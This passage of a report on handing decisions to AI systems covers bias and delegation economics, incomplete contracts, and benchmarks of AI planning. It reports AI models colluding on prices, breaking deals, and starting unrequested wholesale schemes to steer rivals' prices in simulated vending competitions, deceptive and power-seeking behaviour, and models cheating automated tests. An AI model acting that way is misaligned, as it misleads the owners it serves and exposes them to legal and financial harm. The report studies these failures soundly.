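If she delegates, the manager overshoots by *b* every time and she loses *b*². With a manager who charges $10 too much (*b* = 0.1), she loses 0.010, far less than she would by guessing. With one who charges $30 too much (*b* = 0.3), she loses 0.090, slightly more than by guessing. The two losses are equal when the manager charges about $29 too much.

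She could also ask him for the right price and then decide for herself. But if she simply believed him, he would name the price he wanted. If she took $10 off whatever he said, he would add $10. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this problem. It shows that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the true value falls in.

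With *b* = 0.1, the manager can credibly say "low" if the right price is below 0.3 on the scale ($230) and "high" if it is above. The owner then picks the middle of the interval, $215 or $265. When the right price is exactly $230, the manager wants $240, halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't mind which she picks. He prefers $215 if the right price is lower and $265 if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie about which interval it is in.

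Her average loss over an interval of length *L* is *L*²/12, by the same reasoning as for the full range. That is 0.0075 for the low interval and 0.041 for the high one. The right price falls in the low interval 30% of the time and in the high one 70%, so her overall average loss is 0.031.

Advice gets vaguer as the bias grows, because each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. At *b* = 0.1 the lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, and a third interval won't fit. At *b* = 0.3 the second interval would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, but the whole scale is only 1 long. The manager then can't say anything she should believe, so she has to guess.

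| Who sets the price | Loss when *b* = 0.1 | Loss when *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, guessing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Owner, after asking the manager | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Manager | 0.010 | 0.090 |

In this model, delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed person than to ask him for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. For example, if the owner already knew that the right price was between $240 and $260, her loss from guessing $250 would be only 0.003, and she should not delegate even to the manager with the $10 bias.

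Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the $10,000 example, a veto did harm only by discouraging research. In Dessein's model, the manager already knows the answer, but the prospect of a veto gives him a reason to propose whatever the principal will approve, so she learns less from his proposal.

Limiting the manager's choices works better. The economist Andreas Kleiner describes a line of research, going back to Holmström in 1977, on principals who let a biased delegate choose from a restricted set of actions. Suppose the owner lets the manager with the $30 bias charge any price up to $270. If the right price is below $240, which happens 40% of the time, he overshoots by $30 as before, at a loss of 0.09. Otherwise he charges $270, which is within $30 of the right price, and the average loss is 0.03. Her overall expected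 loss is 0.054, well below the expected loss from guessing. So with a bias of 0.3, delegating is worthwhile only if the owner limits the manager's choices.

### An adviser with no stake in the answer

Suppose a forecasting tool replaces the manager. It has the same information but no stake in the price, so it reports the right price and the owner charges it. She loses only *c*, the effort of reading the report and making the decision. If she instead lets a system set the price, and its price is off by *b*, she loses *b*². She should keep the decision when *c* is less than *b*² and hand it over when *c* is greater.

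She has to put her time and her pricing errors on the same scale to compare them. If missing by $10 on 500 bicycles costs the shop $200 in profit, then $200 corresponds to a loss of 0.01. Suppose reading the report and setting the price takes an hour of her time, worth $60. That makes *c* 0.003, and she should keep the decision if the system would miss by more than about $5.50. If she has only 50 bicycles to sell, missing by $10 costs $20, but the hour still costs $60. Now *c* is 0.03, and she should hand over the decision unless the system would miss by more than about $17. She can sensibly keep large decisions and hand over small ones to the same software. If the price needs resetting every hour, she incurs *c* every hour, and any delay while the shop waits for her adds to the loss.

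The owner delegated to the sales manager because he had information that she couldn't get from him undistorted. If she can get it from the truthful tool, a system that pursues an objective no longer has the advantage of knowing more than she does. She then has reason to hand over the plan only if her time for making decisions is scarce and the system departs little from her aims.

Handing over a decision can then be sensible even if it makes the decision worse. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reach the same conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where people delegate some decisions to machines although human input would have improved them. An owner who keeps the decision also has to do the work that *c* represents. If she approves a planning system's price without reading the reasons, she has in practice handed over the decision, and she loses both *b*² and the time she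 spent clicking "approve".

The comparison assumes that a tool would tell the truth. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI adviser has a stake in the decision. They gave eight language models the sales manager's role, told them the true number, their bias and how they would be scored, and asked for a message to the decision-maker. They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With a bias of 0.12, messages in the most informative equilibrium would score 0.18, but the models averaged about 0.82, excluding one that often broke the format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

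The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. A decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so she loses far less than the theory predicts. The owner would have to know the bias, though, and the researchers estimated the correction they used to read the messages from cases in which they knew the right answer. Some models could also be strategically vague. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory called for, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages.

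Those models got their biases from a prompt. An adviser that learns from reward might behave differently, but in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) also expect it to be informative. They analyse an adviser that adjusts its messages according to the payoff they bring, while the decision-maker responds as well as she can. If the adviser's and decision-maker's interests differ, the learning never settles down but moves in cycles, during which the messages stay highly informative and payoffs exceed those of any static equilibrium. Together, the two papers suggest that the owner's loss from asking a slightly biased AI for advice could be smaller than the 0.031 in the table, which strengthens the case for keeping the plan.

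### When the bias is unknown

The owner in the model knows *b*, the system's bias, which is hard to know about real software. Suppose a system is perfectly aligned with her nine times out of ten and is off by 0.5 the tenth time. Its average bias is 0.05, and a steady bias of that size would give her a loss of 0.0025. But her average loss is a tenth of 0.25, or 0.025, ten times as much. Because the model squares the error, rare large departures matter more than frequent small ones, and a short trial can easily miss the large ones.

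Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse delegation by someone who is unsure of both an AI system's aims and its beliefs in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They first ask when she should be willing to delegate every decision to the system. She would have to agree with its preferences between any two courses of action if she learned exactly what it believes and wants. They conclude that such universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

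Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will have to accept or refuse a bet on it. Her adviser shares her values and will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes he is always on the right side but far too cautious, so it will certainly rain if he says 60% and certainly stay dry if he says 40%. She should let him decide about the bet whatever the odds. He will sometimes refuse a bet she would have taken after hearing his forecast, but he does at least as well as she could without it.

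Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call reach, meaning the options that the delegate has and the situations it will meet. A system that can negotiate with buyers in twelve languages will face different choices than the owner would alone. If it charges $10 too much per bicycle but finds buyers willing to pay $40 more, she may still do better by delegating, despite the bias. Reach can also be a reason not to delegate, even if she would trust the system with any particular decision. A system that negotiates all day may get into high-stakes disputes that she would never have started.

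### What nobody wrote down

Prices are unusually easy to model because a price can only be too high or too low. But an objective such as "sell them by the end of March for as much as you can" leaves out many things the owner cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with a problem familiar to economists and lawyers. Aligning a delegate perfectly with a principal would require a complete contract, which specifies the delegate's reward for every action in every circumstance. People almost never write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

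The same reasons apply to AI. Designers fail to think of some circumstances and decide that others aren't worth describing. They also care about some things that can't be observed or expressed in a form that a system can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified objectives as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, since nobody can list every possible output and score each one correctly.

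People can work under incomplete contracts because they also respond to consequences the contract doesn't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human mover on the same terms would walk around the vase because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Her contract therefore has an implied term about vases. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't reproduce her judgment, because breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

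Language models have learned from human writing what people expect of one another, so a modern system told to move boxes would probably know not to break a vase on the way. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) still ask how to build AI agents that can fill gaps through shared norms, as people do. Moving boxes is also closer to an instruction than to an objective, so instructions have gaps too. However, an owner who gives instructions can check each result before asking for the next piece of work, while a system given an objective may have to fill many gaps before she sees anything.

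Parties who expect to learn more later sometimes deliberately sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in designers who plan to revise a system's rewards. The owner could likewise hand over the clearance for a week, then restate the objective once she has noticed that the system is promising free repairs for life. Each revision takes time, so she still spends some time deciding even when she delegates.

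### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Even if the owner knows exactly what she cares about, she may be able to measure only part of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, she will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. It may be better to pay her a fixed salary, even though the scores are available and provide some information about her teaching. Another economic study describes a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs fixing.

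A teacher neglects problem-solving because her time is limited, but an AI system might have all the time it needs and still neglect whatever its score leaves out, if doing so raises the score. The bicycle shop can measure its March takings precisely, but not whether customers bought frames that fit them. Selling a customer the wrong size for $240 raises the takings, which don't reflect the $600 he would otherwise have spent at the shop over the next few years. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward the measurable part of a task less strongly than they could, or not at all.

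This gives the owner a reason to prefer instructions regardless of how well the system plans. A request for three adverts and a list of competitors' prices resembles the teacher's fixed salary, because it asks for work without scoring the final result. Such requests make most sense when much of what she values is hard to measure. If takings are nearly all that matters, as they might be in a closing-down sale, she loses less by giving the system an objective.

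### How an AI delegate differs from an employee

Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work to some extent, so firms have to monitor workers or give them incentives. Developers can in principle design an AI system's rewards so that it never shirks, which would save firms the cost of this supervision. This is one reason Hadfield and Koh think AI could let firms grow much larger.

But an employee's desire for money is useful as well as expensive, because it lets economists solve the problem of biased delegates by proposing to sell them the business. If the owner sells all 500 bicycles to a wholesaler for a lump sum, the wholesaler keeps whatever he gets for them and has every reason to find the right price. The owner no longer needs to know his aims or check his work. But an AI system has no money of its own and no use for the profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that "selling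 the firm" to a machine would mean giving it the principal's true objective, which is hard to write down.

Reputation is also a weaker safeguard with AI agents than with people. An employer can ask a person for references, and a dishonest trader finds it hard to get credit. Hadfield and Koh note that these protections depend on legal identities and lasting records, which took centuries to develop and which AI agents mostly lack. Without secure records, an agent might be able to erase or falsify its history. It is also unclear how much a good record should count when a developer can replace the system with a new version overnight.

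The owner can't simply inspect the software to learn the system's aims, because machine learning produces systems whose goals are opaque even to their developers. These systems may not even have stable aims. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the textbook maximiser of expected utility, but also newer work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. If they aren't, the owner has no single *b* to estimate. She can still measure how far the system's past decisions were from the ones she would have wanted, but this helps her less in predicting the next decision.

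Such errors are harder to average out when copies of one system run every shop, because the copies are likely to make the same mistake in the same week. If the owner had ten shops, each with a different manager, some managers would charge too much and others too little, so the chain's total takings would be fairly steady.

The law gives her limited protection if something goes wrong. Under ordinary agency rules, a principal is liable only for what her delegate does within his actual or apparent authority. An assistant hired to sell bicycles plainly has no authority to sell the shop's van. Hadfield and Koh doubt that the limits will be as clear for a system whose only instruction is to make $1 million, or that users will have reliable technical ways to enforce them.

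## How well do today's systems plan when given only an objective?

The sales manager in the pricing example always knew the right price, so the owner only had to worry about whether he shared her aims. An AI system could share all her aims and still plan badly. Most tests start after somebody has made the plan, so it is hard to find out how well such systems plan.

Suppose the owner asks for a program that relists unsold bicycles every night. Running the program would show her only how well the system carries out a task she chose. To test its planning, she would have to give it a deadline and control of the stock and prices, then see how much money it had made by the end of March. Real tests fall between these two. A long task leaves some decisions to the system even when the result is specified in advance, and people who write an objective often choose part of the strategy too.

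### Tasks with a fixed result

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the best-known measure of execution, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

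P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half. If a model had a horizon of 12 hours and *k* were 1, it would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 12-hour estimate is more reliable.

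A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, so a model doesn't have an even chance at each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and never on another third.

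Long tasks require some planning. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long horizon is therefore evidence that a model can keep revising its steps towards a fixed result. But METR chooses the result, describes it clearly and supplies an automatic test for it, so the horizon doesn't measure whether the model would have picked a result worth reaching. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also has to check for runs in which the model cheated the test, and how it scores those runs affects the horizon.

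Paid freelance work is closer to ordinary business. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the test came out, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score on the July 2026 leaderboard.

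Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 4.2% of the projects, although half of them took a person 11.5 hours or less and the model's METR time horizon is about 12 hours. The gap may have causes other than poor planning. Many of the projects require graphical software that AI systems still operate poorly, and a client may be harder to satisfy than an automatic test.

The clients had also made most of the strategic decisions. One brief is for a flat-style animated advertisement of about 60 seconds, to fit a voiceover supplied by the client, a tree-care company. The company had already decided that it needed a video, how long it should be and what it should say. In this report's terms the brief is a large instruction, though the animator still has to plan the scenes. An objective would be to get the company more customers, and the best way to do that might not involve a video at all. Brand and Burnham (2026)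 similarly note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two other tests of paid work are well-defined and relatively self-contained. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but for this reason they don't think high scores would show that AI can automate whole digital professions. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

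### Running a shop

A system that runs a business has far more to decide. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarises the rules. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The prompt tells the model to maximise profit and to act without waiting for a user.

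Over the year the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but it can process only about 69,000 at a time. Without its notes and reminders, it might have no record in June of what it agreed with a supplier in March. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test also adds complications to the original Vending-Bench, including adversarial suppliers and delays.

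In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol had $9,619. Astra finished with about 31 times its starting money, so it evidently kept the business in order for the whole year. Its strategy is harder to judge, because the ranking compares the models only with each other and not with what a competent shopkeeper would have earned.

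Newer models don't always do better. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, in a post that Backlist indexes, wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 and that its developer's safety documentation explained why: it was less robust when other agents tried to take advantage of it. A shopkeeper who plans stock well can still lose a lot of money by believing a dishonest supplier.

Andon Labs also tests models in competition with one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival simulated vending machines on a busy street in San Francisco and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. TechFeed, relaying a report by TechCrunch, adds that Opus 5 started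 selling wholesale without being told to, and offered rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

The wholesale business is the clearest case in these tests of a system finding a strategy that the objective didn't mention. Opus 5 had to see its competitors as possible customers and use its position as their supplier to influence their prices. A real owner might not want that plan, since an agreement that influences competitors' prices could be illegal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several of Anthropic's models. Both good strategy and unscrupulous dealing can raise the account balance, so a higher score doesn't always mean a plan that an owner would approve.

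Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company had installed seven physical machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, while people restocked the machines for a fee. Sales passed $14,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.

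Anthropic ran a shop of this kind with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) explains that Claudius could browse the web, take notes, talk to employees on Slack and ask Andon Labs to restock. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its objective, which was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The prompt gave Claudius part of the strategy along with the goal, and warned against very large orders.

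Claudius lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and that it went through an identity crisis. Selling the cubes below cost was a basic mistake that anyone could have caught by comparing the price with the supplier's invoice.

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius software for tracking customers and stock. It also added other AI agents, including one that acted as chief executive and another that made merchandise. Claudius expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as this phase went on. However, a market-news summary, also titled *Project Vend*, reports that at one point revenue had reached $2,649 against a quarterly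 target of $15,000. The Decoder found that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles.

This is real progress, but it is hard to know how much of it came from better planning. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the division of labour, and kept adjusting them throughout the phase. Its staff, rather than Claudius, made some of the most important strategic decisions. They redesigned the original arrangement when they saw it wasn't working, and they decided to open in other cities because employees there felt left out.

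The results so far don't compare Claudius with a human manager either. A controlled study would give several human managers and several AI systems similar shops with the same stock, tools and starting money, tell them all to make as much profit as they could, and compare the accounts after a few months. Someone would also need to check how they made the profit.

### Research with and without a score

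The same model did very well in one study of AI research in 2026 and very badly in another. In both cases it received a goal and had to work out how to reach it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's methods and scores. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent started again.

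The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on the *n* benchmarks, which is the *n*th root of their product. A method that closed 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 40% on another and none on a third would score zero, so an agent had to make progress on every benchmark to score well. It also had to avoid making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

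The agents' scores rose on all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on all ten in a benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains persisted in longer simulated conversations, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults became less common but didn't disappear. In some runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

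Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

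Their other comparison is more relevant to planning. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores, so having a person choose the approach brought no measurable benefit here. But the agents' methods mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of them used one established approach, and across the ten faults the range of ideas narrowed slightly while the scores improved.

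In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 much less guidance. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives are no longer the kind it was built for. The agents' goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. They had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who had worked on each question for months then reviewed the result.

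The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poor and the writing hard to follow. Yet the agents completed all the engineering without help. They repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a paper earning at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

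Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the experiment on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found much the same weaknesses. They have not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, which are newer or stronger than Opus 4.8.

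| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents received | A known fault and benchmarks that measured it | A research question |
| What they had to produce | A training method that raised the scores | A paper worth publishing |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each attempt | Written reviews from AI systems |
| Final judgement | Further automatic tests | The researchers who had studied the question |
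| Outcome | Improvement on all ten faults | Two rejections |

An agent in the study by Chen and colleagues lost only about half an hour of training when it tried a bad method, and it could tell from the score that the method was bad. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments would support it, and when the evidence was strong enough to abandon an idea. A conference paper also needs a point that other researchers care about, and the agents had no score that measured this.

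People had also planned more of the work for Chen and colleagues' agents, choosing the faults and benchmarks and building the loop of proposing, training and scoring. After each attempt, the software started a fresh session with a file recording what the agent had already tried, so the agent didn't have to decide to start again. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the contrast comes from checkable success alone. To find out, researchers could take Kirgis and colleagues' questions and force the agents to begin a new approach after every few rejections.

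Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because it was easy to check. They cite Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, on research questions where human judgement is unreliable, an AI's work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The reviewers were confident about the two rejected papers because the papers were bad enough, but they could have accepted a bad paper that was more polished.

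### Why the plans fail

A plan can fail because it starts from a bad idea. A plan that starts well can still fail because the system forgets what it was doing or carries on when the plan has clearly stopped working. The tests give some evidence about which of these failures is most common.

The agents' first ideas were better than their final papers would suggest. Both reviewers for Kirgis and colleagues found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own starting hypotheses. But the agents tested them on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and dropped an idea as soon as one of these weak tests went against it. Since they began with their most ambitious idea each time, they threw out the best ones first. David Africa, a researcher who reviewed one paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

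Forgetting is a smaller problem than it might seem. The best models can run the simulated vending business for a year, and on the Remote Labor Index a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. According to the Center for AI Safety, models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but may finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. An early analysis of failed projects found that 46% had poor-quality work and 15% had inconsistencies between files, such as a house whose design changes from one view to the next.

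Forgetting is still a problem in longer research projects. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested started with a schedule for how long they should explore, then didn't follow it. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers the agents wrote exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A bug in the supporting software may have contributed to these failures. It forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. But the run with fewer restarts had the same weaknesses.

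It is harder to say whether the agents noticed that their plans had failed, although they were told. Kirgis and colleagues had given them an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts, although it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones and its reviews were usually slightly less harsh. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. One agent tried six approaches to its question and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours before the original deadline defending the conclusion that no solution of this kind existed.

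The agents reported these results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues checked the final papers for invented or misleading findings and found no significant cheating of that kind. But an agent could acknowledge that an experiment had failed and still not change its plan enough. The set-up may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to say that they had nothing worth publishing. Both agents could still have tried something else, because they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

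GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so when it had a candidate worth testing on a larger scale, it could hardly afford the test. Deciding how much to spend on each stage is part of the high-level strategising that Grace describes, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do it.

On freelance projects, systems often don't notice that their work is bad. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be too optimistic about what they produce, so it added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. This improved the results. The critic helped less in the research experiments, probably because it requested a different kind of change. An animator can fix a missing file or badly timed sound without rethinking the video, but a researcher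 who learns that her data can't answer the question may have to throw away several days' work.

The critic also has to identify faults correctly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In an architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to see this.

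The bicycle shop owner has an advantage over the clients and the conference reviewers because she sees sales results every day. A system that planned her clearance could tell within a week that the bicycles weren't selling. It would then have to work out whether the price was too high or it had chosen the wrong marketplace. If it behaved like the agents in the research experiments, it might keep cutting the price by $5 on a site that hardly any cyclists visit.

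## How far do users and firms hand over the plan in practice?

Advertisers were giving software a goal and a budget well before anyone asked a language model to run a shop. Google opened its Performance Max campaigns to all advertisers in November 2021, and Meta followed with Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022. With both products, the advertiser defines success, sets a budget and supplies some pictures and text. The software then decides who sees the adverts, where they appear and how much to pay for each one.

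### Advertising by objective

Suppose the bicycle shop owner gives Performance Max $2,000 and asks for the most profitable sales it can find. Whenever somebody searches Google, watches a YouTube video or opens a page with advertising space, Google runs an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. For each auction, the software estimates how likely the advert is to lead to a sale. In simplified form, it ranks the opportunities by

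(*p* × *v*) / *c*

where *p* is the chance of a sale, *v* is what the sale is worth to her and *c* is the cost of the advert. It buys from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.

A click on a search advert might cost $1.20 and have a 4% chance of leading to a bicycle sale on which the owner makes $60. That is an average return of $2.40, or $2 for each dollar spent. If a video view costs 5 cents and has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to the same sale, it returns $1.20 for each dollar. The software would buy the search clicks first and turn to video when it ran out of search clicks with better returns. It uses one calculation to choose the audience, the placement and the bid, which a marketing manager would have considered separately. But the owner has already set the price of the bicycles and decided to sell them through advertising, so she has handed over only part of the plan.

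Meta wants businesses to hand over more. In a May 2025 interview with the technology writer Ben Thompson, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a business that tells Meta its objective, connects a bank account and then only has to read the results, without supplying pictures, choosing an audience or measuring anything itself. That October, Zuckerberg told investors that advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through Meta's fully automated advertising tools, about 30% of its advertising revenue at the time.

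Not all of this spending shows that advertisers prefer to hand over the plan. In 2022 Google automatically converted two older types of campaign to Performance Max, so some advertisers became users without choosing to. A business that wants to advertise in Google's search results or Facebook's feed also has to buy the space in whatever form the owner sells it.

The best-known figures on returns come from the companies that sell the advertising tools. Google said in 2023 that Performance Max brought advertisers over 18% more conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser counts) at a similar cost per conversion. Meta reported from 15 tests in 2022 that its automated shopping campaigns cut the cost per purchase by 12% compared with advertisers' usual campaigns. Neither figure shows how many of the customers would have bought anyway.

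That number can be large. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that when eBay stopped paying for adverts on searches that included its own name, it kept 99.5% of the clicks, because people used the free search results instead. The experiment is older than Performance Max, but any system that counts every sale after a click as a success will tend to spend money on customers who would have come anyway. Statistical methods can't easily correct for this afterwards. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) compared 15 randomised experiments at Facebook with estimates that didn't use the randomisation, and found that the estimates were often far from the true effect.

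The owner could run her own experiment by withholding the adverts from a random half of the nearby towns. Suppose the software reports 100 sales for her $2,000, or $20 a sale. If sales in the towns without adverts suggest that 60 of those customers would have come anyway, the adverts brought in 40 sales at $50 each. She still makes $10 a sale, but she thought she was making $40. To learn whether the software plans better than she does, she would also need to run the campaign by hand in another group of towns.

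Advertisers have complained that they can't see what the software is doing. For years Performance Max didn't show them how it had divided their money between search, video and other channels, and it gave them few ways to keep their adverts off particular searches. In 2024 some of Meta's advertisers told *The Verge* that Advantage+ had spent their daily budgets within hours and brought in few sales. An owner who can't see where the money went can't tell whether the photographs or the audience was the problem, and learns little for her next campaign.

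In 2025 Google gave advertisers a breakdown by channel and let them exclude searches from a whole campaign, but it left the bidding to the software. Many of these advertisers apparently want a machine to make the plan, as long as they can see it and forbid parts of it.

### Delegating to a general system

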